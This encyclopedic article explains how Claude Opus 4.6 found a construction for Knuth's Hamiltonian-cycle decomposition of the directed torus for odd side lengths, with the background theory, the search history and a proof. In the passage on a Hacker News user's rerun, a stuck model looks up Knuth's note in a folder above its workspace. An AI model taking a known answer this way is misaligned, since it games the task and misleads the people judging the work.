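# Claude Opus 4.6 and Knuth's Hamiltonian cycle decomposition problem

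## The problem, and what was known before February 2026

In late February 2026, Anthropic's large language model Claude Opus 4.6 solved half of a graph theory problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. The problem asks for a rule that divides the one-way links of a three-dimensional grid into three closed routes, each passing through every point exactly once. Claude's rule works whenever the side of the grid is odd. Filip Stappers, a friend of Knuth's, gave Claude the problem and checked its answer by computer for every odd side from 3 to 101. Knuth (2026) then proved the rule correct in *Claude's Cycles* and described how Claude found it.

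Knuth, then 88, is the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, a multivolume work he is still writing. He opened his note by admitting that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Other people using other models settled the case of even side lengths within days, and by September 2026 a proof covered grids of every dimension.

### The grid and its cycles

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between some of them. In a directed graph, or digraph, every link is a one-way arrow called an arc. The digraph in Knuth's problem is easiest to picture at side 3, where each vertex has three coordinates i, j and k, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, and is written as three digits in a row. The 27 vertices, from 000 to 222, are arranged like the small cubes in a 3 × 3 × 3 block.

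Three arcs lead out of each vertex. Each arc adds 1 to one coordinate and leaves the other two unchanged, so the arcs from 011 lead to 111, 021 and 012. The addition is modulo 3, which means that adding 1 to 2 gives 0. The arcs from 222 therefore lead to 022, 202 and 220. Knuth uses the word "bump" for adding 1 to a coordinate in this way.

A grid of side m has m³ vertices, with coordinates from 0 to m−1 and arithmetic modulo m. Each vertex has three arcs out and three arcs in, so there are 3m³ arcs in total. Mathematicians call this digraph the directed torus D₃(m), after the doughnut shape made by joining the opposite sides of a square. Because the grid wraps around, it has no boundary, and every vertex looks exactly like every other.

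A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along the arcs that visits every vertex exactly once. It is named after William Rowan Hamilton, who made a game out of such routes on the dodecahedron, but the idea is much older. Knuth (2025), in *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles*, traces it back through the knight's tours of ninth-century chess players and Kashmiri poets.

Such a cycle is easy to write down for the 27-vertex grid. It repeats a nine-step pattern three times, where each pattern bumps i twice and then j, i twice and then j again, and i twice and then k. Starting from 000, the first eight steps go to 100, 200, 210, 010, 110, 120, 220 and 020, which completes the vertices with k = 0, and the ninth step goes to 021. The route then visits all the vertices with k = 1, followed by those with k = 2, and the 27th step returns to 000.

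That cycle uses 27 of the 81 arcs. A decomposition divides all 81 among three Hamiltonian cycles, so that each arc lies in exactly one of them.

### What Knuth asked, and what he already had

The problem, as Stappers later worded it for Claude, is to find "a general decomposition of the arcs into three directed m³-cycles" for all m above 2. Knuth wanted one general rule, with m as a parameter, that anyone could apply to a grid of any size. A table of 27 choices solves the problem for m = 3 but doesn't help with m = 5.

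The problem is restricted to m > 2 because no decomposition exists for m = 2, as Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved in 1982. That case is easy to check because the grid has only eight vertices and 24 arcs. *Hamilton Decompositions of Equal-Side Directed Tori* (Park, 2026) counts twelve directed Hamiltonian cycles in it, and any three of them include two that share an arc.

The question came up while Knuth was drafting a section on Hamiltonian paths and cycles for his book. According to Knuth's *Recent News* (2026), the draft is a preliminary sketch for a later part of Volume 4C and is publicly available online. He had solved the case m = 3 himself, and he then asked for a generalization in the answer to one of the exercises.

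Stappers found decompositions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, which in Knuth's judgement made it highly likely that they exist for every m above 2. As of February 2026, however, there was no known way to write down the cycles for a grid that nobody had searched. A solution for m = 16 is a table of 4,096 choices, one for each vertex, and the table for one m need not resemble the table for the next.

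### Why it is hard

Each of the three cycles we want, numbered 0, 1 and 2, must leave every vertex once, and no two can leave a vertex by the same arc. There are therefore six ways to match the cycles with the three arcs at each vertex, and each way can be written as a permutation of the digits 0, 1 and 2. A direction rule chooses one of these permutations for every vertex. For m = 3 there are 6²⁷ direction rules, or about 10²¹. A computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 30,000 years to try them all. For m = 5 there are about 10⁹⁷.

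A sensible search drops a partial choice as soon as something goes wrong, so it doesn't have to try every complete choice. This makes the task manageable for m = 3, but the most important kind of failure can't be detected until late in the search.

One requirement on a direction rule can be checked at each vertex separately. No cycle may enter the same vertex twice, so the three arcs that arrive at a vertex must belong to three different cycles. The obvious rule, under which cycle 0 always bumps i, cycle 1 always bumps j and cycle 2 always bumps k, meets this requirement everywhere but doesn't produce Hamiltonian cycles. In the grid of side 3, cycle 0 starts at 000, goes to 100 and 200, and is back at 000 after three steps. Its arcs form nine loops of three vertices instead of one loop through all 27. Park (2026) observes in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* that in the grid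 of side m, the same rule splits each of the three cycles into m² separate loops of length m.

We now change the rule at just three vertices. At 000, 120 and 210, cycle 0 bumps j and cycle 1 bumps i. Cycle 0 then runs from 000 to 010, 110, 210, 220, 020, 120, 100 and 200 before it returns to 000. The change merges three short loops into one loop of nine vertices, and cycle 1 gains a loop of nine in the same way. We could not have predicted this from vertex 000 and the arcs near it, because whether a choice joins loops or splits them depends on where the route goes afterwards, possibly all the way round the grid.

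For a two-dimensional grid, this exchange alone solves the problem. One cycle increments the first coordinate when the two coordinates sum to a multiple of m, and the second coordinate otherwise. The other cycle does the opposite. Park shows in a few lines that both cycles are Hamiltonian for every m ≥ 2.

This exchange is not enough in three dimensions. If one repeats it on each floor of the 27-vertex grid, cycles 0 and 1 never leave the floor where they started, and cycle 2 is still in nine pieces. Cycle 0 needs some arcs that bump k in order to climb. Those arcs come from cycle 2 or cycle 1, which must take others in return. Each exchange rearranges the loops of both cycles involved, so all three cycles have to be repaired together.

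Knuth points out in his draft that deciding whether an arbitrary graph with three edges at each vertex has a Hamiltonian cycle is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The torus is far more regular than an arbitrary graph, and a solution has to exploit that regularity. For instance, every arc raises i+j+k by 1 modulo m and so leads from one layer of the grid to the next, a fact that Claude's search eventually depended on.

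### One Hamiltonian cycle is not a third of the answer

A single Hamiltonian cycle is easy to find, so a natural plan is to remove one and split what remains into two more. This works well for some graphs. Knuth's draft includes an undirected graph with 64 vertices and six edges at each vertex. Eric Weisstein split it into three Hamiltonian cycles by choosing the first at random, deleting it, and looking for two more in the remainder. The graph has so many Hamiltonian cycles that he needed only a few trials.

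In the directed torus the plan can fail, as it does for the cycle described above that fills the 27-vertex grid floor by floor. Removing that cycle leaves every vertex with two outgoing arcs and two incoming ones, which two cycles, A and B, would have to share. The removed cycle bumps i 18 times, so nine arcs that bump i are left. They start at the nine vertices whose coordinates add up to 2 or 5.

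Suppose that A takes the arc from 200 to 000. B must also reach 000, so it must use the only other remaining arc into 000, which comes from 020. This leaves A with the other arc out of 020, which bumps i and leads to 120. The only other remaining arc into 120 comes from 122, so B must use it, and A is again left with the arc that bumps i. The forced moves continue through 221, 011, 110, 212, 002 and 101 and return to 200. A then has all nine remaining arcs that bump i, and B has none. But a route that never changes i can reach at most nine vertices, so B is not Hamiltonian. If B takes the arc from 200 to 000 instead, the same argument shows that A is not Hamiltonian.

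So this cycle is not part of any decomposition of the 27-vertex grid. It is a classical sequence that Knuth calls the modular m-ary Gray code and describes in an earlier volume of his book. Claude also constructed it early in its search, and noted that the remainder had a "rigid structure making decomposition difficult". The three cycles of a decomposition have to be chosen together from the start.

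### What the older theory covered

Graph theorists had studied grids of this kind for decades as Cartesian products of directed cycles. Each coordinate has its own cycle, and each step advances one coordinate and leaves the others unchanged. The cycles may have different lengths, but Knuth's grid is the product of three cycles of the same length m.

The theory is complete for products of two cycles because of the chain of forced moves described above. Each vertex has only two outgoing arcs, so the choice at one vertex settles the choice at the next vertex along the diagonal, and so on until the diagonal closes. If the cycles have lengths a and b, and d is their greatest common divisor, there are exactly d diagonals. A Hamiltonian cycle must bump the first coordinate on r of them and the second coordinate on the remaining s. William Trotter and Paul Erdős showed in 1978 that a Hamiltonian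 cycle exists exactly when there are positive whole numbers r and s with r + s = d such that r has no common factor greater than 1 with a, and s has none with b. For lengths 3 and 4 the greatest common divisor is 1, which is not a sum of two positive whole numbers, so that product has no Hamiltonian cycle.

Kevin Keating's criterion for decomposition into two cycles requires r and s to pass the same test when exchanged, because the arcs that the first cycle leaves unused form a second route with the two values exchanged. Park gives the example of lengths 3 and 6, where d = 3. The pair r = 2, s = 1 passes, so there is a Hamiltonian cycle. The exchanged pair r = 1, s = 2 fails because 2 divides 6, and no other pair adds up to 3. A product can therefore have a Hamiltonian cycle and still not decompose, even in two dimensions. When both lengths equal m, the pair 1 and m−1 passes in either order,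 which agrees with the simple solution for square grids.

With a third cycle, each vertex has three outgoing arcs, and the choice of arc at one vertex no longer determines the choice at its neighbour. This freedom makes single Hamiltonian cycles abundant. Stephen Curran and David Witte proved that every product of three or more directed cycles, each of length at least 2, has one. But the two-cycle criteria rely on tracking choices along diagonals, which no longer works with this freedom, and nobody had a comparable criterion for decomposition.

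The undirected version of the problem was solved long ago. Anton Kotzig proved that the undirected product of two cycles decomposes into Hamiltonian cycles, and Marsha Foregger extended this to products of several cycles. Their theorems do not apply to D₃(m) because they allow routes to step backwards along a coordinate, which the directed links of D₃(m) prevent.

The nearest published result in 2025 concerned Hamiltonian paths, which visit every vertex once but need not return to their start. Darijani, Miraftab and Morris (2025), in *Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles*, proved that a product of two directed cycles always contains two such paths with no arc in common, answering a question J. A. Gallian had asked in 1985. They proved the same for four or more cycles, but some cases with three cycles remained open. Their theorem allows cycles of unequal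 lengths, which Knuth's problem does not, but it is otherwise weaker because it gives only two paths, whereas Knuth wanted three Hamiltonian cycles. The remaining gaps at three factors are some evidence that this case is awkward. According to Park, theorems about single Hamiltonian cycles covered the three-dimensional torus, but theorems about decomposition stopped at two factors.

### In what sense the problem was open

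Knuth had posed the problem himself while writing, and had worked on it for several weeks. It had no name and no history of published attempts. He called it an open problem, which can mislead because the term usually suggests a question that specialists have tried and failed to answer for years.

Knuth grades the exercises in his draft by difficulty, and a rating of 46 or more marks a research problem. In the preface he lists several of these, then separately mentions other unsolved questions that he posed more casually, inside the answers to exercises. The torus question was one of these. Exercise 224 of the same draft, which concerns Hamiltonian cycles in a different family of digraphs, was rated 46 in April 2026; Li (2026) resolved it in May. Knuth also asks readers in the preface whether the problems are still open, and says he fears he is "woefully ignorant" of much of a vast field.

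The fear had some basis. Knuth's 2 March revision of his note cited only the 1982 impossibility proof and two of his own works. He added the paper by Darijani and her colleagues to the references on 6 March, after Keston Aquino-Michaels, one of the people who later worked on the even case, had come across it. Knuth acknowledged that he had missed the paper and correctly noted that it does not solve the decomposition problem.

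A second candidate is harder to rule out. Meng and Huang had published conditions under which a finite abelian Cayley digraph decomposes into Hamiltonian cycles. The vertices of a Cayley digraph are the elements of a group, and its arcs each add a fixed element. D₃(m) is an example, since its arcs add 1 to one coordinate modulo m. Park, who cites the result, describes the conditions as sufficient in general but necessary only when each vertex has two arcs out. He does not credit Meng and Huang with any three-dimensional case, and he refers the reader to work from 2026 for three-dimensional constructions. Their theorem may still have covered some values of m without anyone remarking on it. None of the older work that Knuth or Park cites gives a rule for all odd m, let alone for all m above 2.

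## How Claude searched: 31 explorations in about an hour

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words, which included no hint about method and no request for a proof. Claude Opus 4.6 had been released three weeks earlier, on 5 February (Willison, 2026). It is a reasoning model, meaning it can write out a long chain of working before it answers, and in this session it could also write and run Python programs.

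Stappers also told Claude to record the result in a file called plan.md after every run of a numbered test program. "Do not start the next exploration until the previous one is documented here," he wrote. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time and loses that text in a restart, but a file on disk remains.

In *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper*, the blogger vaibhawvipul says that Stappers gave Claude his computer results for sides up to 16. Knuth mentions only the problem statement and the coaching about documentation.

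Claude found the rule for odd m at exploration 31, about an hour after the session began, so each exploration took about two minutes on average. Stappers quickly sent the news to Knuth, who heard it on 27 February and dated his note the next day.

### Formulas, brute force and serpentines

Claude began by restating the problem as choosing a permutation of 0, 1 and 2 at every vertex, which is the direction rule described earlier. It then looked for a simple formula. It allowed only three of the six permutations, 012, 120 and 201, so that a single number g (0, 1 or 2) at each vertex sets the direction of all three cycles there. Cycle 0 takes direction g, cycle 1 takes g+1 and cycle 2 takes g+2, modulo 3. For m = 3, this reduces the number of possible rules from about 10²¹ to 7.6 trillion, and a formula for g might work for every m.

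Claude tested linear formulas, where g is the remainder when ai + bj + ck is divided by 3 for some fixed a, b and c, and some quadratic ones, but none worked. With g = i in the grid of side 3, for instance, cycle 0 bumps i at 000 and arrives at 100. Because i is now 1, it bumps j from then on, so it circles through 100, 110 and 120 and never returns to 000.

In exploration 2, Claude tried brute force on the grid of side 3. It used depth-first search, which fixes the choice at one vertex, moves on to the next, and backs up at a dead end. Claude recorded that the search was too slow without a good way to discard partial choices that could not lead to a solution.

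In exploration 3, Claude turned to the two-dimensional grid and found what it called a serpentine pattern. The route bumps the first coordinate m−1 times, then the second once, and repeats this m times. For m = 3 it visits 00, 10, 20, 21, 01, 11, 12, 22 and 02 before returning to 00. The unused arcs form the same route with the coordinates exchanged, so this is essentially the simple two-dimensional solution described earlier.

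Knuth found this step "really impressive". Claude had recognized the grid as a Cayley digraph and used the standard notation for one, although nothing in the prompt mentioned groups. It had also written the pattern for general m but said it was only considering m = 3, and Knuth could see no reason for saying so.

In exploration 4, Claude extended the serpentine to three dimensions, producing the modular m-ary Gray code, the route that fills the grid floor by floor. Claude's formula, as written, gave 15 steps instead of 27 for m = 3, which Knuth treated as a typo and corrected. Claude then deleted the cycle and, in exploration 5, searched the remaining arcs for two more. It found some cycles, but none that completed a decomposition. For m = 3, the chain of forced moves in the remaining arcs shows that none could.

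Knuth says little about the next nine explorations. He mentions that Claude tried several approaches, including one that concentrated on the vertices where i+j+k is congruent to −1 modulo m. This focus was reasonable because the three-dimensional serpentine bumps i everywhere except at those vertices, but it led to no progress at this stage.

### Splitting the grid into layers

In exploration 15, Claude introduced the idea on which the eventual solution depends. It grouped the vertices into m layers, which it called fibers, according to s, the sum of a vertex's three coordinates modulo m. Each arc raises one coordinate by 1 modulo m, so it also raises s by 1 modulo m. Every arc therefore leads from layer s to layer s+1, with layer m−1 leading back to layer 0.

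Each layer has m² vertices, because i and j can each take any of m values and together determine k. Claude used i and j as coordinates, which turns each layer into an m × m board. Every bump moves the route to the next layer's board. Bumping i also moves it one square along one axis, bumping j moves it one square along the other, and bumping k keeps it at the same position. In the grid of side 3, for example, 012 is in layer 0 at position (0, 1), and its three arcs lead to positions (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 1) in layer 1.

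The layers make the problem smaller because a cycle that leaves layer 0 returns to it after exactly m steps. We can ignore the steps in between and track only where on the board the cycle returns. The return map is the function that takes each starting square to the square where the cycle returns. Park proves that a cycle is Hamiltonian exactly when its return map runs through all m² squares in a single loop.

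Claude first tried rules in which the permutation depends only on the layer. For m = 3, its version made each cycle bump i, j and k in turn, so each cycle returned to its start after nine steps. No rule of this type can work for any m. If all the vertices in a layer have the same permutation, a cycle makes the same combination of bumps on every trip through the layers. After m trips each coordinate has risen by a multiple of m, so the cycle returns to its starting point after at most m² steps, before it has visited every vertex.

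Claude also tried a random local search, which found solutions for m = 3 but no general pattern. In exploration 18 it wrote the layered version of the problem as a program and returned to systematic search. The program found a decomposition for m = 3, a case Claude had given up on in exploration 2, in 0.1 seconds after examining 10,932 partial choices. Knuth doesn't explain why this search succeeded, but the layers let a program discard bad choices early, because it can check whether two arcs of the same cycle enter one vertex as soon as it has filled in a single layer.

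In the solution from exploration 18, all nine vertices of layer 0 used the same permutation. Claude called such a layer uniform, then looked for the same feature in a larger grid.

### Many solutions and no pattern

In exploration 20, Claude used simulated annealing, a random search that starts from an arbitrary assignment and makes small changes to it. It keeps changes that help, but sometimes accepts one that makes the result worse, because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. For m = 4, this produced a decomposition that also had a uniform layer.

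In exploration 21, Claude returned to the two-dimensional serpentine, this time as a way of moving around the board. It defined a function Q that sends (i, j) to (i, j+1) if i+j is congruent to m−1, and to (i+1, j) otherwise. Applying Q repeatedly visits all m² squares in one loop, as a return map must.

A uniform layer helps by changing how many times a cycle applies Q on each trip through the layers. If a cycle follows Q on every layer, each trip applies Q m times, so the return map takes every m-th square of the loop. This splits the m² squares into m separate loops, and the cycle is not Hamiltonian. If the cycle instead bumps k throughout layer 0 and follows Q on the other m−1 layers, its position on the board doesn't change in layer 0, so the return map takes every (m−1)-th square. Because m−1 has no factor in common with m², the return map reaches every square before it repeats, and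 the cycle is Hamiltonian.

This gives one cycle, but the other two need arcs as well. If a second cycle follows the mirror image of Q on the same m−1 layers, the third must bump k at every vertex of those layers. Its moves then depend only on the layer, which makes the cycle too short, as we have just seen. Each of the three cycles must therefore use part of the serpentine. Claude found that combining a uniform layer 0 with a version of the serpentine on all other layers looked promising if and only if m is odd. This is the first difference between odd and even m in Knuth's account.

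Claude still had no construction, and it went back to simulated annealing on a larger scale. During exploration 24 it reported solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but saw no way to generalize them. Stappers already had solutions for every m up to 16, so more examples would be of little use without a recognizable structure. After exploration 25, Claude concluded that simulated annealing could find solutions "but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

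### A near miss

Claude now put the layers aside and proposed to "think directly about what makes a Hamiltonian cycle". In exploration 27, it took the three-dimensional serpentine as cycle 0 and obtained the other two cycles by rotating the coordinates. Where cycle 0 bumps i, cycle 1 bumps j and cycle 2 bumps k, and the other directions rotate in the same way.

Claude checked that all three cycles were Hamiltonian for every m from 3 to 9. They are Hamiltonian for every m, because they are the same route with the axes renamed. Claude also checked whether any two of them used the same arc, and found conflicts at only 3(m−1) of the m³ vertices, all in layer m−1. For m = 9, that is 24 of 729 vertices.

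We can work out where these conflicts come from. Outside layer m−1, the cycles simply bump i, j and k respectively, so they never compete for an arc. Inside layer m−1, they behave as follows:

| Cycle | Usual move in layer m−1 | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | bumps j | bumps k if i = 0 |
| 1 | bumps k | bumps i if j = 0 |
| 2 | bumps i | bumps j if k = 0 |

If none of the coordinates is 0, the three moves are all different. But at 011, in the grid of side 3, cycles 0 and 1 both bump k, and no cycle bumps j. A similar conflict occurs at every vertex of the layer with a 0 coordinate. Each coordinate is 0 at m vertices of the layer, which gives 3m, but this counts the three vertices with two zeros twice. There are therefore 3m−3 conflicts, the number Claude reported.

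Although there were few conflicts, Claude couldn't find a small repair that fixed them, and in exploration 29 it proved that many plausible repairs were impossible. Knuth doesn't reproduce the proof, but a short argument rules out the most natural repair, which changes only the choices in layer m−1.

Cycle 0 bumps i on all the other layers. If it also bumps i at some vertex of layer m−1, it returns to its starting vertex after only m steps. So cycle 0 can't bump i in this layer, and for the same reason cycle 1 can't bump j and cycle 2 can't bump k. At each vertex of the layer, cycles 0, 1 and 2 must therefore bump either j, k and i respectively, or k, i and j.

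Suppose a vertex has the first option, so cycle 0 leaves it by bumping j. One other vertex in the layer could send cycle 0 to the same destination, by bumping k. It has the same i, with j higher by 1 and k lower by 1. To avoid a collision, it must have the first option too. Repeating the argument shows that all vertices in the layer with the same i share an option. The same reasoning for cycle 1 shows that all vertices with the same j also share one. The whole layer must therefore be uniform, and then every cycle closes after at most m² steps.

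So no repair confined to that layer can succeed, and the small number of conflicts had made the attempt look much closer to a solution than it was. Claude wrote that the result "kills" its approach of combining one special layer with rotation. It concluded that the direction rule had to be free to take different values at vertices such as 012, 120 and 201, which are rotations of one another.

### From exploration 30 to exploration 31

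Claude then went back to a solution that simulated annealing had found in exploration 20 and looked at how the choices varied within each layer. The permutation depended only on j in layer 0 and only on i in layers 1 and 2.

Exploration 20 probably produced several solutions, and Claude now picked up one for m = 3. Knuth mentions only the one for m = 4 with a uniform layer when he describes that exploration. But layers 0, 1 and 2 are all the layers of a grid of side 3, and a layer whose permutation varies with j isn't uniform.

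The observation made the solution much simpler to describe. A decomposition for m = 3 is a table of 27 permutations, nine for each layer. If the permutation within a layer depends on only one coordinate, each layer needs just three entries. The whole table then has nine entries, and a pattern in them is easier to extend to larger grids.

A layer whose permutation depends only on j has another advantage. The vertices with a given j form a row of the board. Bumping i moves each vertex of the row to the next position in the corresponding row of the next layer, and bumping k moves it to the same position in that row. Either way, the m vertices of one row lead to the m vertices of the other, each exactly once. If one cycle bumps i and another bumps k, they can therefore exchange these moves along the entire row without either of them entering a vertex twice. Rules of this kind satisfy the local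 requirement for every m, and the only question left is whether each cycle forms one loop or several.

Claude had been right that annealing alone couldn't produce the construction, but annealing did find the example the construction came from. The missing step was to read that example in the layer coordinates from exploration 15, which Claude had put aside a few explorations earlier.

In exploration 31, Claude turned the pattern into a Python program that takes m as a parameter. The program treats layer 0, layer m−1 and the layers between them as three cases, and in each case it uses a single coordinate to choose between two permutations. It produced valid decompositions for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, the largest of which has 1,331 vertices and 3,993 arcs. Claude wrote, "All three cycles are Hamiltonian, all arcs are used, perfect decomposition!" The evidence at this point was these five successful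 tests, and Stappers's wider check and Knuth's proof came afterwards.

### What went wrong during the session

Knuth's numbered account makes the search look more orderly than it was. Stappers told him that Claude sometimes stopped on random errors. Stappers then had to restart it, and some of the earlier search results were lost.

Claude also did not reliably follow the instruction about plan.md, even though Stappers had written parts of it in capitals and added "No exceptions". He had to repeat the instruction after every two or three test programs, which comes to about ten to fifteen reminders over 31 explorations. These reminders were about keeping records, and Knuth describes no mathematical suggestion from Stappers during the search for the odd case.

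The record-keeping was important to the result because exploration 30 used a solution from ten explorations earlier. If a restart had wiped out that solution, Claude could easily have generated others for m = 3, but they might not have had the same regularity. The solution from exploration 18, for instance, had a uniform layer 0 and had not led to a construction.

When Stappers asked Claude to continue with even m, it eventually could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suspected that the session had become too long. Many programming tools replace the earlier part of a long session with a summary, and one reader described how this loses details that a model had worked out by trial and error. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had direct knowledge of the session. One reader asked whether Stappers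 had used Claude's chat website or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and got no answer.

### What record there is

Knuth's note is the only detailed account of the search, and it comes without the session log or plan.md. Its references link to a program from Stappers's later work on even m and to a complete conversation in which another model proved a result about the even case, but not to a record of the 31 explorations. Knuth's 16 March revision of the note didn't add one.

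Knuth's note is a selective account of the search. He identifies only 15 of the 31 explorations by number and covers explorations 6 to 14 in a single sentence. He quotes short passages of Claude's text, but not the impossibility argument from exploration 29 or the solution that Claude reread in exploration 30. He gives the final program only as a simplified translation into C. Readers can check the rule completely, but they have to rely on Knuth and Stappers for how Claude arrived at it.

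A Hacker News user called lhl tried to repeat the search and published the session logs. The first attempt was spoiled because the model, when it got stuck, looked for Knuth's note and found a copy one folder above its working folder.

After removing the note, lhl ran three models separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex each found a different solution for odd m from 5 upwards. Claude Opus 4.6 tried more approaches than either, but lhl reports no solution from it. So other models available at the time could solve the odd case, and Claude could fail at it. One run per model is too few to estimate how often Claude would succeed.

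In lhl's reruns, a fairly simple file of standing instructions told the models how to work. All three, including Claude, wrote a program to check solutions before they began searching, logged the exact commands they ran, and recorded the approaches that failed. Some of Stappers's reminders about documentation might therefore have been avoidable with different instructions.

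## The construction for odd m and why it works

Claude's final program uses a direction rule with only six cases. To apply it at a vertex, we add the three coordinates modulo m to find the layer s, and then look at either i or j:

| Layer | Condition | Permutation | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | 012 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m−1 | 210 | k | j | i |
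| 0 < s < m−1 | i = m−1 | 201 | k | i | j |
| 0 < s < m−1 | i ≠ m−1 | 102 | j | i | k |
| s = m−1 | i = 0 | 210 | k | j | i |
| s = m−1 | i ≠ 0 | 120 | j | k | i |

In each permutation, 0 stands for i, 1 for j and 2 for k. The three digits give, in order, the coordinates that cycles 0, 1 and 2 bump. For example, in the grid of side 5, the coordinates of vertex 301 add up to 4, so it is in layer m−1. Its i is not 0, so the permutation is 120. Cycle 0 bumps j and goes to 311, cycle 1 bumps k and goes to 302, and cycle 2 bumps i and goes to 401.

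Within each layer, one permutation applies everywhere except on one line of m vertices. The line is the row j = m−1 in layer 0, the column i = 0 in layer m−1, and the column i = m−1 in every layer between them. On this line, two of the cycles exchange their moves, and the third moves as it does in the rest of the layer. As we saw earlier, an exchange along a whole line never makes a cycle enter a vertex twice, whether m is even or odd, so it remains to prove that each cycle visits every vertex.

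In a large grid, most vertices have the permutation 102, about 97% of them for m = 101. If every vertex had it, each cycle would split into 10,201 short loops, as with the obvious rule. The other 3% of vertices have to join each cycle's loops into one, for all three cycles at once. Claude's first formulas could not have produced this rule, because they allowed neither 102 nor 210.

### Cycle 0 in the grid of side 3

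Knuth prints cycle 0 in full for m = 3, beginning at the vertex where i has just become 0. These are the first nine steps:

| Vertex | Layer | Condition | Cycle 0 bumps | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | 1 | i ≠ 2 | j | 002 |
| 002 | 2 | i = 0 | k | 000 |
| 000 | 0 | j ≠ 2 | k | 001 |
| 001 | 1 | i ≠ 2 | j | 011 |
| 011 | 2 | i = 0 | k | 012 |
| 012 | 0 | j ≠ 2 | k | 010 |
| 010 | 1 | i ≠ 2 | j | 020 |
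| 020 | 2 | i = 0 | k | 021 |
| 021 | 0 | j = 2 | i | 121 |

The nine vertices in the first column are all the vertices with i = 0. The cycle then visits the nine vertices with i = 1, from 121 to 120, and the nine with i = 2, from 220 to 222. At 222 it bumps i again, from 2 to 0, and returns to 022 after 27 steps.

Cycle 0 bumps i only in layer 0, and only when j = m−1, so it stays at one value of i for a long time. In the grid of side 3, it visits every vertex with that value before i changes. The proof has to show that the same happens for every odd m.

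### From m³ vertices to m² squares

The proof uses the return map from Claude's layered version of the problem. A cycle visits layer 0 once every m steps, and the return map sends the square (i, j) at one visit to the square at the next visit.

In the example above, cycle 0 visits the vertices of layer 0 in the order 000, 012, 021, 111, 102, 120, 201, 210, 222. These correspond to the squares (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2) on the board. The return map takes the last square back to the first, so the map links all nine squares in a single loop.

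Whenever the return map does this, the cycle is Hamiltonian. A loop of m² squares takes m² × m = m³ steps, so the cycle first returns to its starting vertex after m³ steps. It can't visit any other vertex twice on the way, because the rule gives each cycle only one way out of a vertex. After a repeated visit, it would go around the same closed loop forever and never return to its starting vertex. The m³ steps therefore visit all m³ vertices of the grid.

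The converse also holds. If the return map first comes back to a square after r moves, the cycle closes after rm steps, and it misses part of the grid unless r = m². For m = 101, the return map reduces the question from 1,030,301 vertices to 10,201 squares.

If we start at 0 and keep adding a fixed number a modulo m, we reach all m values exactly when a and m have no common factor greater than 1. With m = 9 and a = 2, the values are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5 and 7, then 0 again. With m = 8 and a = 2, they are only 0, 2, 4 and 6. The return maps of Claude's three cycles move in steps of 1 and 2, up or down, so a step can share a factor greater than 1 with m only when m is even.

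### Cycle 0

Suppose that cycle 0 is in layer 0 at square (i, j). If j = m−1, it bumps i. Otherwise it bumps k, which leaves it on the same square. It doesn't bump i in any other layer, so i then stays the same until the next return. The change in j depends on the value that i now has:

- If i = 0, the cycle bumps j in the m−2 middle layers and k in layer m−1. Adding m−2 is the same as subtracting 2 modulo m, so j falls by 2.
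- If i = m−1, the cycle bumps k in the middle layers and j in layer m−1, so j rises by 1.
- For any other i, the cycle bumps j in all m−1 layers after layer 0, so j falls by 1.

We can check this against the example for m = 3. From (0, 1), j falls by 2 to −1, which is 2 modulo 3, matching the next square, (0, 2). At (0, 2), j = m−1, so i rises to 1 and then j falls by 1, which gives (1, 1). From (1, 2), i rises to 2 and j rises by 1 to 3, which is 0 modulo 3, giving (2, 0).

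The return map reaches every square because it visits them one column at a time, where a column is the set of squares with the same i. Since i changes only in row m−1, the cycle has just left that row when it enters a new column. Within the column, j changes by the same amount at every return, either −2, −1 or +1. If m is odd, none of these steps has a common factor with m, so j takes all m values and reaches m−1 last. Then i rises again. After m columns, the cycle has visited all m² squares and is back where it started.

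For m = 5, the order of the squares is as follows:

| i | Values of j, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0, 3, 1, 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 in each column |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Knuth's listing for m = 5 matches this. Its layer-0 vertices with i = 0 appear in the order 023, 000, 032, 014 and 041, and 141 comes immediately after 041.

Knuth doesn't use the term "return map", but he also divides the cycle by the value of i and lists the vertices with s = 0 in each part. For i = 0 he follows k, which rises by 2 whenever j falls by 2. Only this step of his proof for cycle 0 requires m to be odd. For the other values of i, the cycle would visit the whole column even if m were even.

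### Cycle 1

Cycle 1 has a simpler rule. It always bumps j in layer 0 and i in the middle layers. In layer m−1, it bumps j if i = 0 and k otherwise.

Between consecutive visits to layer 0, i therefore falls by 2 and j rises by 1, so the return map takes (i, j) to (i−2, j+1). If i starts at 2, it has fallen to 0 by the time the cycle reaches layer m−1, so the exception applies and j rises by 1 more, which takes (2, j) to (0, j+2).

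In the grid of side 5, for example, cycle 1 leaves 000 by bumping j and then bumps i three times, going through 010, 110 and 210 to 310. This vertex is in layer 4, and i is not 0, so the cycle bumps k and arrives at 311. It has moved from square (0, 0) to square (3, 1), which matches the formula. The next squares are (1, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 4). At (2, 4), i = 2, so j rises by 2 and the cycle comes to (0, 1).

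After five returns, i has taken every value once and is back at 0, while j has risen from 0 to 1. The next five returns raise j to 2, and so on. Likewise, for every odd m, i takes each of its m values once during m returns, including 2, so j rises by m+1, which is 1 modulo m. Every group of m returns therefore brings the cycle back to the same i with j one higher. It takes m such groups to bring j back to its starting value, so the return map visits all m² squares before it repeats.

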